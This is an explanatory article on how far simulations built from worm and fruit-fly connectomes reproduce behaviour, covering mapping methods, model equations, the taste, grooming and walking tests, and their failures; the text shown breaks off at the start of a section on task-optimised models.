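# How far copying a brain's wiring reproduces its behaviour, and what this means for deploying copies nobody understands

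## What a wiring diagram records and how it becomes a simulation

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. Biologists have finished connectomes for a few small animals, including the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Researchers load these maps into computer simulations, stimulate some simulated neurons and watch which others respond. Their results bear on an old proposal that copying an animal's nervous system part by part could reproduce its behaviour, without anyone first working out how the parts produce it. If the proposal is right, people could one day run a working copy of a brain that nobody understands. Engineers already do something similar when they train one artificial neural network to imitate another.

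### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and inputs from other cells raise or lower that voltage. In many neurons, when the voltage rises past a threshold, it triggers a spike, a brief pulse that travels along the cell's branches to its contacts with other cells. Most neurons in *C. elegans*, and several kinds of cell in the vertebrate retina, transmit smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes.

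At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron stores a neurotransmitter in small packets. When a signal arrives, the packets release it into the gap between the two cells, which the review *Gap junctions* gives as 20 to 30 nanometres wide. The neurotransmitter then binds to receptors on the receiving cell, which change that cell's voltage. The synapse is excitatory if this makes the cell more likely to fire and inhibitory if it makes the cell less likely to. The effect depends on the receptor as well as the neurotransmitter. Glutamate, for example, mostly excites neurons in the vertebrate brain but mostly inhibits them in the fly brain.

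An electrical synapse, or gap junction, is a direct channel between two neurons whose membranes lie 2 or 3 nanometres apart. Current passes through it without a transmitter. Neurons also release neuromodulators, chemical signals that often spread outside synapses and change how other neurons respond to their inputs.

### How researchers make a connectome

White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) produced the first wiring diagram, of a worm, in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They fixed worms in osmium tetroxide, set them in resin and cut them with a diamond knife into sections about 50 nanometres thick. They photographed the sections under an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses. They then labelled each neuron's cross-sections in pen, following the neuron from print to print through about 8,000 prints. They listed every synapse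 twice, once from each partner's side, so that an entry with no counterpart exposed a probable mistake. The finished diagram had 302 neurons, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 contacts onto muscle. It combined overlapping stretches from several animals, one of them a male, so no single worm had exactly this nervous system. The team relied on the wiring being nearly the same from worm to worm. Later corrections raised the counts, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) uses a version with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions.

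A fly has several hundred times as many neurons, too many to trace by hand. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, started from existing electron microscope images of one adult female's brain, which had been cut into sections 40 nanometres thick. Software aligned the images, and a neural network found the boundaries between cells and joined the pieces into neurons. People then spent about 33 person-years correcting the network's errors, separating neurons it had merged and reattaching branches it had dropped. Other programs marked the synapses and predicted each neuron's transmitter from the images. The finished map has 139,255 neurons.

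It stops at the neck, though. About 1,300 descending neurons carry commands from the fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, which turns those commands into coordinated muscle activity. Rachel Wilson of Harvard told The Transmitter that earlier connectomes were "kind of a brain in a vat" (*Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*). Two maps published in 2026 cover both the brain and the nerve cord. In June, Wilson and an international group described a female's in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. A male's followed in September. Berg, Beckett and colleagues had released it as a preprint in 2025, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, after running seven microscopes for 13 months. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

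| Map | Published | Neurons | Detected synapses with both neurons identified | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | 302 | not comparable | traced mostly by hand |
| Female fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | about 42% (54.5 of 130 million) | 33 person-years |
| Female fly, brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | 155,916 | 18% | 38.6 person-years |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | about 166,700 | 40% | 44 person-years |

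Maps that their makers describe as complete or dense still lack many usable synapses. A synapse is usable only if the reconstruction ties both of its sides to a known neuron, and the receiving side usually sits on a thin twig that the software failed to attach. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that nearly all connections with more than nine synapses survive the losses, and the 2026 female map agrees well with earlier ones on the relative strength of connections between cell types. So the missing synapses probably do less harm than one might expect from their number, provided the losses are even. They are not quite even, because synapse detection in the 2024 map works worst on sensory neurons, where most simulations begin.

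### What the map gives and what it omits

For each neuron, a fly connectome gives the shape, the position, the cell type, a list of partners, the number and location of the synapses with each partner, and a predicted transmitter. Simulations use the synapse count, the number of synapses from one neuron to another, as a stand-in for connection strength. A good deal that affects activity is absent:

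- Electrical synapses, which the worm's map includes but which the fly images are too coarse to show.
- Synapse sign, meaning whether a connection excites or inhibits, which modellers infer from the predicted transmitter.
- Additional transmitters, since some fly neurons release more than one and the map assigns each neuron only one.
- Receptor types, which determine what a given transmitter does to the receiving cell.
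- True synaptic strength, which can differ tenfold between an inhibitory and an excitatory synapse.
- Synaptic delay, the time a signal takes to cross.
- Excitability, or how strongly a neuron responds to a given input, which depends on ion channels that electron microscopy barely registers.
- Neuromodulation, including the peptides that act at a distance from where a neuron releases them.
- Plasticity, the rules by which synapses strengthen or weaken with experience.
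- Ongoing activity, since the tissue is dead when the microscope images it.
- Glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain, few of which anyone has proofread.
- The body, with its muscles, joints and hormones, and the world it moves in.

White and colleagues saw part of this problem in 1986. They warned that peptide signals might not act at discrete contacts and so would not appear in micrographs, and they thought their diagram was unlikely to match the functional connections exactly. Forty years later, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* notes that recordings to confirm which of the worm's synapses excite and which inhibit are still lacking. Nobody knows how much of the list a good copy needs, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, calls the question of which biological details are necessary central and unresolved.

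### From map to simulation

The modeller begins with a matrix, a square table with one row and one column for every neuron. Each entry is the number of synapses from the column's neuron to the row's neuron. For the 2024 fly brain, the table has about 19 billion entries. Dorkenwald and colleagues count a connection only when it has at least five synapses, because smaller ones may be detection errors. That leaves about 2.7 million connections, so roughly one entry in 7,000 is nonzero.

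The modeller then gives all of a neuron's outgoing connections the same sign, excitatory if the neuron's predicted transmitter is acetylcholine and inhibitory if it is GABA or glutamate. If the prediction mistakes an excitatory transmitter for an inhibitory one, or the reverse, every one of those connections gets the wrong sign.

The matrix is only a table of numbers, so the modeller has to add a rule for what a neuron does with its inputs. The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which a neuron sums its inputs into a single voltage that leaks back towards rest when input stops. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and the voltage resets. The model treats the whole cell as one point, although Dorkenwald and colleagues note that parts of some large fly neurons work somewhat independently.

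The rule needs parameters that the connectome does not record: a resting voltage, a threshold, a leak rate, a delay, and a conversion from synapse count to voltage change. Modellers commonly set these in one of two ways. The first is to take typical values from the literature and give every neuron the same ones. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes the best-known example, a 2024 whole-brain fly model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which scales every connection by a single constant found by trial and error. The second is to train the model until it performs a task that the circuit is thought to perform, and keep the resulting values.

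Finally, the modeller picks an input and a readout. The input may be a set of sensory neurons made to fire at a chosen rate, or a film shown to a simulated eye. The readout may be the firing of particular motor neurons, or the movements of a virtual body whose limbs are linked to the simulated brain by some rule.

Only the connection matrix comes directly from the map; researchers choose the rest. A successful run is therefore evidence about the wiring and those choices together. To separate the two, researchers need a shuffled control, which is the same simulation with the wiring randomised. If the control does just as well, the success did not depend on the real wiring.

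### Four meanings of "reproducing behaviour"

Published claims of success refer to different things. Some are based on comparing the simulated neurons' activity with recordings from living animals, ideally recordings that weren't used to build the model. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports such a comparison for a simulated optic lobe, the part of the fly's brain that processes vision. The simulated motion-detecting neurons responded much as 26 earlier studies had found. A model can succeed in this sense without reproducing any movement, and the match may cover only one small circuit.

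A simulation can also identify which neurons matter for a behaviour. In a model of taste, switching on sugar-sensing neurons activated neurons that help extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. Experimenters then silenced those proboscis neurons in living flies, and the flies stopped extending the proboscis in response to sugar. This was a clean test of whether the model had found the right neurons, but a model can do that while getting their firing rates and timing badly wrong.

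Producing the right motor output requires more, since the model must generate commands that make a body walk, groom or turn as the animal does. The readout can mislead if a trained controller sits between the simulated brain and the simulated body, because the controller may produce the movement on its own. Mineault looked into a series of demonstrations that spread online after the male fly's map came out, including one of a virtual fly playing the video game Beat Saber. That demonstration's creator said the system had overtrained on one song and could not play others.

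In the most demanding of the four meanings, a copy reproduces the animal's whole repertoire in situations that nobody used to build or tune the model. A copied fly would court, fight, navigate, and remember which smells went with food, and it would respond to an unfamiliar environment as the original fly would have. Mineault wrote in September 2026 that getting even one full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome was still a research problem, so no simulation is close to this. People could rely on a copy outside the conditions it was tested in only if it met this standard.

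### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report on what copying a human brain would require, makes a similar distinction. In the report, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version. Suppose a system has a state $x(t)$ that changes under inputs $I$ by a rule $f$, $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and produces outputs $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A second system has its own state $X$, update rule $F$ and output rule $G$. It simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, $F$ is the same rule as $f$ once each state of one system is paired with a state of the other. The outputs then agree because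 the inner workings agree, not because someone chose $G$ to make them agree. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that this is too strict for brains, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. They suggest accepting a copy whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory or report that it was missing. Many inner mechanisms could have produced the same diary, and the text does not contain enough information to show which one did.

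Connectome simulations now test another proposal from Sandberg and Bostrom's report. Under the heading "Little need for whole-system understanding", they suggest that emulating a brain takes only a database of all the necessary low-level information and the local rules by which brain states change from moment to moment. It might be possible to run the copy without knowing why the brain is organised as it is. The proposal depends on having all the necessary information. Sandberg and Bostrom call a model an emulation only if it has every relevant property of the original, and a simulation if it has only some of them. Given the omissions listed above, today's connectome models are simulations by that definition, though they copy far more of the mechanism than a diary does.

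### Seung against Movshon

On 2 April 2012 two neuroscientists debated the question "Does the brain's wiring make us who we are?" (Zimmer 2012, *The Great Brain Debate*) at Columbia University. Sebastian Seung, then at MIT, had just published a book arguing that it does. He held that the way to understand perception, memory and disorders such as schizophrenia was to trace every connection between a brain's neurons. Anthony Movshon of New York University did not object to collecting the data, but said, "I just don't think the connectome is the way to do it" (Hutton, *Brain Brawl*).

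Movshon argued that a connectome describes the cells of one individual, while the big questions call for patterns of wiring and activity common to many brains. He also argued that seeing the physical parts that carry out a computation does not reveal what the computation is. Some of what matters may be molecular, he said, citing work on switches inside neurons that seem to maintain memories and that no wiring diagram would show. He compared the connectome to computer hardware, which reveals nothing about the software running on it. NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), by a blogger who watched the livestream, found that analogy weak because Movshon had also said that evolution built brains for specific purposes. Seung retreated from the larger claims in his book, saying near the end, "All I want to do is map some connections!"

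The sharpest exchange was about the worm, whose connectome had been available for 26 years but had not explained the animal. Seung replied that recording from the worm's neurons was technically difficult. Carl Zimmer, the science journalist who moderated with the broadcaster Robert Krulwich, pointed out that this should not matter if Seung's hypothesis were true. If the wiring determines what the neurons do, someone who has the wiring should be able to work out their activity without recording it. NeuroDojo criticised the moderators as too dismissive, because the map had guided a great deal of research on the worm. That is a fair defence of the map's usefulness, but it doesn't answer Zimmer's point, because the wiring could be indispensable to research and still not be enough to predict what the animal will do.

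## The view that wiring carries most of the behaviour

Twelve years after his debate with Movshon, Seung put his case in a form that experimenters could check. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) traces the field to a belief that "the computational capabilities of the brain depend strongly on the connectome". Seung cites the fly circuits that compute visual motion, heading direction, and reward and punishment, all of which rely on specific patterns of connection. But physiologists already knew what those circuits did before anyone explained them from the wiring, which made the explanations easier to find. So Seung tried to predict the function of cells that nobody had recorded.

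In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated nearly every neuron in a fly's brain. They concluded that knowing how the neurons connect and which neurotransmitters they use is enough to reliably describe the whole path from sensation to motor command, "at least at a coarse level".

Shiu's group and Seung both claim that the wiring, together with the sign of each connection, may restrict what a circuit can do so tightly that crude guesses about everything else are usually good enough. They don't think the properties missing from a connectome are unimportant. A simple test is to give every neuron in the simulation the same guessed properties, so that the neurons differ only in their connections, and count how many predictions are correct. If most are, the differences that the connectome leaves out can't have mattered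 much to those predictions.

### Why flies suit the argument

Anatomists can recognise the same types of neuron from one fly to the next. The Transmitter reports that circuits have so far looked strikingly similar across individuals, though not identical. Tests of a fly simulation compare the wiring map of one dead fly with the behaviour of living ones. If behaviour depended heavily on details unique to each fly, the comparison would usually fail.

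Similarity between flies doesn't by itself show that wiring carries most of the behaviour, because flies presumably also share the ion channels and receptors that each cell type makes. A success could be due to those as much as to the wiring. The simulation leaves them out, so its success is stronger evidence for the role of wiring.

The similarity also makes the tests possible. Geneticists have bred flies in which light switches a chosen cell type on or off, a technique called optogenetics. A modeller can predict that activating a particular neuron will make the fly extend its proboscis, and an experimenter can then activate it with light and see whether the fly does so. Few other animals allow this for so many cell types.

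This argument works best for behaviour that all flies share, such as reaching for sugar or cleaning the antennae. It gives much less support for copying what one fly has learned, because a map of a different fly's brain would not contain the first fly's memories, however well it predicted the reflexes.

### Predicting what unrecorded cells do

Each optic lobe of the fly has about 40,000 neurons of more than 200 types, and physiologists have recorded the visual responses of fewer than a fifth of those types. Seung chose three related types called Dm3. Anatomists had known about these types since 1970, but nobody had recorded from them. The Dm3 cells get their main input from cells called Tm1. Each pixel of the compound eye has one Tm1 cell, which responds to a spot about one pixel wide.

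For each of 1,273 Dm3 cells, Seung plotted on a hexagonal grid how many synapses it receives from the Tm1 cell at each position. The plots were narrow strips, typically about four times as long as wide. One typical cell took its strong inputs from three Tm1 cells in a row, although its branches spread much further. The strips of the three Dm3 types lay along the three main axes of the grid. If a Dm3 cell adds up its inputs, it should respond best to an edge or bar lying along its strip. Seung therefore predicted that Dm3 cells detect oriented edges, as some cells in the mammalian visual cortex do.

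He made a similar prediction for three TmY types that exchange connections with Dm3, then followed the wiring to cells that carry signals out of the optic lobe. One of these, LC15, receives input from all three TmY types, so it should respond to bars at any angle. Recordings show that it does. This supports the method, though less than a correct prediction about Dm3 would, because the LC15 result had already been published.

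The wiring alone doesn't determine what another output cell, LC10e, detects, because that also depends on the cell's threshold, which the connectome doesn't include. LC10e's main variant takes input from two TmY types that prefer different orientations, and the two inputs come from neighbouring patches of the visual field. If the threshold is high, the cell will fire only when both inputs are active, which would make it a detector of corners or T-junctions. If the threshold is low, either input is enough, and the cell will respond to a plain edge at either angle. Seung points this out himself, and he inferred from the recordings that LC15 has a low threshold. He also doubted that a full simulation of the network would predict any better yet, "because so many model parameters are unknown at present".

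Some evidence weighs against inferring each cell's function from its connections. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford compared predictions from connectome-based simulations with recordings from the fly's visual system. According to The Transmitter, they found that larger neurons did not respond to proportionally larger areas, though many models assume they do. Seung's method doesn't need that assumption, because he counts inputs and ignores how far the branches reach. Currier and Clandinin also found that cell types sharing an input did not necessarily respond alike, which is more of a problem for his method.

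### A whole brain with one fitted number

Shiu and colleagues built the kind of simulation that Seung had hesitated over. They used 127,400 neurons from an earlier release of the 2024 female brain map and gave every one of them the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule. For neuron $i$, with voltage $v_i$ and a variable $g_i$ for the input it has recently received:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

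When neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by $w_{ji}$ after a short delay. The size of $w_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ multiplied by 0.275 mV, and its sign is positive if $j$ is excitatory and negative if $j$ is inhibitory. The voltage then drifts towards $V_{\text{rest}} + g_i$ while $g_i$ decays.

| Parameter, the same for every neuron | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, and voltage after a spike | −52 mV |
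| Threshold | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant, $T$ | 20 ms |
| Decay time of synaptic input, $\tau$ | 5 ms |
| Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 ms |
| Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms |
| Input per synapse | 0.275 mV |

All but the last value came from earlier recordings or models of fly neurons. Shiu and colleagues adjusted the last one until sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 spikes a second drove a feeding motor neuron, MN9, at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. One fitted value is very few for a model of this size. They contrast their model with models trained on a task, one of which has 734 free parameters.

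The equations show how little a single synapse does. Suppose one spike arrives through one synapse at a resting neuron. The voltage above rest is then

$$v(t) - V_{\text{rest}} = w\,\frac{\tau}{T-\tau}\left(e^{-t/T} - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

With $w = 0.275$ mV, $T = 20$ ms and $\tau = 5$ ms, this peaks about 9 ms after the input arrives, at $0.275 \times 0.25^{4/3} \approx 0.0433$ mV. The peak is much smaller than 0.275 mV because the input fades before the slower membrane can fully respond. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, and $7/0.0433 \approx 162$, so about 162 excitatory synapses must be active together to make a resting neuron fire.

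Steady firing needs fewer synapses, because each new pulse arrives before the effect of the last has gone. At 100 spikes a second, one synapse raises the voltage by an average of $0.275 \times 100 \times 0.005 \approx 0.14$ mV, so about 51 synapses will bring the neuron to threshold. A connection of five synapses, the smallest that Dorkenwald and colleagues counted as real, has little effect in either case. This may partly explain why the simulation works despite the errors in the map, which mostly affect weak connections.

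Some of the model's simplifications are severe. It treats the roughly 7% of neurons that probably release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as excitatory. No simulated neuron fires unless the experimenter stimulates it or another neuron excites it, so the simulated brain is silent at rest.

### The taste and grooming tests

Shiu and colleagues started with feeding because the taste neurons and the motor neurons of the proboscis both lie inside the mapped brain. They had the whole circuit even though the map lacked the nerve cord. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, so an experimenter can judge MN9's activity by eye.

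Driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 in every run. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection weights, only 1 of 100 simulations activated it. This control, which many later demonstrations lack, is strong evidence that the real wiring matters to the result. The comparison slightly favours the real wiring, because the value of 0.275 mV had been chosen to make this pathway work with it. It also compares the real weights only with randomly shuffled ones, so it doesn't show how precise the weights need to be.

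Only 45 of the 127,400 neurons responded when the sugar neurons fired at 10 spikes a second, and only 455 responded at 200. Sugar on one side activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits the way a living fly curves its proboscis towards food.

Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the simulation, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. Five of the ten also impair a living fly's response to sugar when silenced. The simulation reproduced these silencing results less well. Silencing three of the five reduced MN9's firing by more than 20%, the cutoff Shiu and colleagues had set, and silencing a fourth had a smaller effect.

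Their most impressive predictions concerned mixtures of tastes. A little-studied group of taste neurons, known by the receptor Ir94e, responds to low salt. Earlier work suggested that these neurons attract flies to it, but in the simulation they suppressed MN9. Strong bitter input could abolish MN9's response even to intense sugar, whereas strong Ir94e input could not. Shiu and colleagues then activated each group of neurons with light in living flies. Both groups suppressed proboscis extension to a weak sugar solution, but only the bitter neurons abolished it for a solution twenty times as strong. The simulation had correctly predicted that the Ir94e neurons suppress the response to sugar, and that they do so less strongly than the bitter neurons.

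The simulated sugar and water pathways share much of their circuitry. At matched levels of MN9 activity, the sugar pathway had 377 active neurons and the water pathway 391, with 250 in common. Shiu and colleagues silenced six cell types that the model predicted were necessary for the response to water, and the response fell for five of them. They also silenced five types that the model predicted were unnecessary, and this had no effect for four of them.

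They then tested the model on a separate circuit, for antennal grooming, which they had not used to fit it. They activated 147 neurons that sense movement of the antenna and looked for cells that, when silenced, reduced the activity of the descending neuron aDN1, a known grooming output, by more than 20%. Apart from aDN1 itself, they found only three, one from each of the other groups that earlier experiments had identified as key to the circuit.

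Two subgroups of these sensory neurons connect directly to an important neuron in the circuit, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the simulation, only the first subgroup substantially excited that neuron, although the synapse counts alone would lead one to expect both to do so. Imaging of living flies confirmed the simulated result. Three apparently inhibitory neurons between the second subgroup and the target could explain the difference, since silencing them in the simulation removed it, though nobody had tried this in a fly. Simulating a connectome can evidently reveal effects that a list of its strongest connections would not.

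### How good is 91%?

Shiu and colleagues could compare 164 of their predictions with experiments, and 91% were right. Most of the 164 come from a single screen, in which they predicted which of 106 cell types from the fly's main feeding region, if driven at 50 spikes a second, would make MN9 fire. They then activated each type with light in ten flies and watched for the rostrum to move.

| | Flies extended the rostrum | Flies did not |
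|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because 92 of the types had no effect in living flies, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%.

The positive predictions are more informative. Of the 11 cell types the model predicted would cause extension, 10 did, whereas 11 types picked at random would have included one or two. It did miss 4 of the 14 types that cause extension. The result depends somewhat on the choice of 50 spikes a second, because at 200 the model made five more false positives.

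Without the screen, accuracy falls to 84%, or about 49 of 58 predictions. This is the better figure, but many of the 58 predictions concern the same few neurons, and the results of some were known before the model existed. Someone who knew the literature on fly feeding would also have guessed a fair number correctly, though nobody has measured how many.

Accuracy stays high when the fitted number changes. Cutting the effect of each synapse by 30% lowered overall accuracy to 85%, and raising it by 30% lowered it to 88%, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate. Making inhibitory synapses 50% weaker or stronger relative to excitatory ones lowered accuracy by only 2 or 3 percentage points. This fits the view, since the exact strengths shouldn't matter much if the pattern of connections determines most of the behaviour.

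The simulation does depend on the sign of each connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. Shiu and colleagues assume that glutamate inhibits, as it mostly does in flies. When they reran the simulation with glutamate as an excitatory transmitter, the bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding, and the false positive rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the brain's neurons probably use glutamate. Researchers learned how it acts from living tissue, because electron microscope images don't show this, so the simulation performs this well only when the wiring map is supplemented with physiological data.

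### Where the model fails

Shiu and colleagues name three cell types from the screen that their model got wrong. Two of them, Phantom and Tentacular, are probably inhibitory. Even so, activating Phantom in a living fly makes the fly extend its proboscis. Phantom connects to another inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which connects to Roundup, a neuron that drives the feeding motor neurons. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Scapula normally inhibits Roundup and that Phantom frees Roundup by silencing Scapula.

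Phantom can't silence Scapula in the simulation, because the simulated brain is inactive at rest and Scapula isn't firing. For the same reason, activating any inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect in this model, whatever its connections. The wiring diagram contains the right pathway, but the pathway works only if certain neurons are already active, and modellers would have to learn their resting firing rates from recordings.

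The third failure, Usnea, has a different cause. Silencing this neuron in a living fly impairs the response to sugar and water, but silencing it in the simulation makes little difference. Shiu and colleagues guessed that Usnea might signal with a neuropeptide. To check, they reduced the activity of *Amontillado*, a gene flies need to process neuropeptides into their working form, in Usnea alone. This had the same effect as silencing the neuron. Usnea's influence on feeding therefore probably depends on a neuropeptide, which synapse counts would not reveal.

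They also don't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, and they trust only broad differences between conditions. They expect it to do badly on circuits with a lot of resting inhibition or neuromodulation, and perhaps on anything that depends on precise timing. The model also leaves out the animal's internal state, which matters even for feeding, because the flies that reach for sugar are hungry. A connectome-based model without hunger predicts the same response for a starved fly and a full one, unless the modeller changes the input by hand.

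The two circuits were also favourable cases, because both have well-known sensory neurons at one end and well-known output neurons at the other, and the response takes a fraction of a second. Most behaviour is harder to define than lifting a rostrum. Others have still used the model widely, including to drive an animated fly. The immediate benefit for researchers is that they have fewer experiments to run. "You don't have to spend months or years chasing down dead ends", Seung told The Transmitter, and in October 2026 The Transmitter's *Fly taste connectome traces paths from sensation to action* described a new map of the taste circuits as a trove of testable hypotheses.

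### A walking rhythm from the nerve cord

Walking is a harder problem than reaching for sugar, because the nervous system has to produce a rhythm. Many animals can walk without input from the brain, so biologists have long assumed that the spinal cord or nerve cord contains a central pattern generator, a circuit that turns a steady command into a rhythmic one. Nobody had found the circuit for walking in any animal when John Tuthill of the University of Washington suggested to his colleague Bing Wen Brunton that they look for it by simulating the fly's nerve cord. Brunton recalled in The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) that she had told him it was a terrible idea and would never work.

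Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, report that it did work. They simulated 4,604 neurons involved in moving the front legs: 1,318 descending neurons, 144 motor neurons and 3,142 neurons that contact those motor neurons. Some neurons in an insect's nerve cord don't spike, so the model tracks each neuron's firing rate $r_i$ instead of individual spikes:

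$$\tau_i \frac{dr_i}{dt} = \left[ r_i^{\max} \tanh\!\left( \frac{a_i}{r_i^{\max}} \Big( I_i + b\sum_j w_{ij} r_j - \theta_i \Big) \right) \right]_+ - r_i$$

The sum adds the neuron's inputs, each weighted by its synapse count and sign, and $b$ is a constant shared by all neurons. $I_i$ is any input the experimenter injects. The neuron responds once its total input passes the threshold $\theta_i$, with a gain $a_i$, and levels off at a maximum rate $r_i^{\max}$. The brackets keep the rate from going below zero, and $\tau_i$ sets how fast the neuron reacts. No neuron can produce a rhythm by itself in this model, so any rhythm has to come from the connections.

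The model has 18,416 unknown values, four for each neuron. Pugliese and colleagues ran the simulation many times, drawing these values at random each time, and looked for results that appeared whatever the values were. They also made large neurons harder to excite than small ones, using sizes measured from the map, and say this was critical to the results.

The parameters were only mildly random. Before the adjustment for size, their standard deviations were only 5 to 10% of their averages, and the averages came partly from a search for settings that gave stable activity. Pugliese and colleagues tested one parameter more widely, varying the average reaction time between 10 and 35 ms. The rhythm persisted, but its speed changed. The simulated legs oscillated at about the stepping rate of real flies, 7 to 15 times a second, but this match depends on choosing a reaction time of about 20 ms.

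They first gave a steady input to each of 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn and scored the resulting rhythm in the leg motor neurons from 0 to 1. Only 37 scored above 0.5, while 455 scored zero and 184 never produced activity that could be scored. The two highest scores, both about 0.98, came from stimulating the left and right copies of DNg100, a neuron already known to make flies walk forward. This result is impressive because nothing in the simulation specified what DNg100 does.

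To find the circuit responsible for the rhythm, Pugliese and colleagues removed neurons from the simulation one at a time, putting a neuron back only if the rhythm stopped without it. In 636 of 1,024 attempts, this left the same three neurons, which they call E1, E2 and I1. DNg100 excites E1, E1 excites E2, and E2 excites I1, which inhibits both E1 and E2. Once E1 and E2 fall silent, I1 loses its input and the cycle begins again. The synapse counts are large, with 187 from DNg100 to E1, 539 from E1 to E2 and 531 from I1 back to E1. The circuit also oscillated when the team rebuilt it from spiking neurons with Shiu's parameter values, including 0.275 mV per synapse.

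Pugliese and colleagues note that a rhythm mathematically requires at least two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron when neurons don't excite themselves, and fly neurons rarely do. A procedure that keeps removing neurons will therefore tend to end near three, so the number itself is not much of a discovery. The more significant finding is that E1 and E2 survived almost every time, in a map of a male's nerve cord and in another of a female's, and that the same three neuron types recur at all six legs. In the full simulation, silencing either E1 or E2 abolished the rhythm, but silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons took over.

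Random errors of up to 10% in the connection weights, close to the uncertainty in the synapse counts, made little difference, but larger errors degraded the rhythm. The errors never created a connection or reversed a sign, so the result shows how exact the counts must be but not how the model would behave with different wiring.

Pugliese and colleagues tested two of the predictions in living flies. In the simulation, the rhythm sped up when DNg100 received stronger input. When they activated DNg100 with light in seven headless flies on a floating ball, the flies stepped faster under the brightest light than under the dimmest. The three-neuron circuit doesn't show this effect on its own, so something else in the nerve cord must contribute to it. The team also tested DNb08, a descending neuron whose function nobody had studied and whose four copies all scored at least 0.8. Activating it in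 ten headless flies produced rhythmic leg movements, though these looked more like feeling for the ground than walking.

DNb08 is the better test because no one knew the answer in advance. But it is only one cell type, and Pugliese and colleagues didn't test neurons that had scored zero, so there is no error rate to compare with the one from Shiu's feeding screen. They also counted any rhythm in the leg motor neurons as a success, a criterion they call quite permissive.

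The most direct test would be to silence E1 or E2 in a living fly and see whether DNg100 can still make it walk. The 2025 preprint predicts that it can't, but the experiment required new strains of fly in which light acts only on those neurons. *Nature* published the study on 28 October 2026 as *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*.

Salil Bidaye's group at the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience started with experiments, then searched the connectome for circuits that fitted the results. Their 2026 preprint, *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, studies flies with reduced feedback from their legs and gives evidence that each leg has its own rhythm generator. The Transmitter reports that the search led to five neurons, one of which belongs to the three-neuron circuit and two to the larger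 circuit that Pugliese and colleagues found for DNb08. The two groups' results therefore overlap, but each group found neurons that the other missed, and neither knows exactly why.

The simulation's clearest failure is in coordinating the legs. Within one leg, some opposing muscles alternated as they should, but other important muscles stayed inactive or showed no rhythm. There was no consistent timing between the left and right legs, even though the simulated network included neurons that connect the two sides. Yet when Pugliese and colleagues activated DNg100 in real headless flies, the legs generally stepped in a coordinated pattern. The researchers suggest that coordination may depend on feedback from the legs, the mechanical links between them through the body, or neural pathways outside the simulation.

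## The view that wiring needs a known task to fill the gaps

Pugliese and colleagues drew their model's unknown values at random, and Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same values. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus and Jakob Macke of Tübingen University think modellers can do better, because modellers often know what a circuit is for. If a circuit detects motion in a living fly, its real values must allow it to do so. Turaga and Macke therefore set the unknown values by training the simulated circuit to do the same job, a method called task optimisation.

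Macke said in a report on the public radio station WRVO (2024) that a connectome "tells you how information could flow from A to B", but not which route it takes. Knowing the task isn't enough either, because many different networks can perform the same one. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Turaga and Macke, tested whether wiring and task together could predict what neither predicts alone.

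### Building the model

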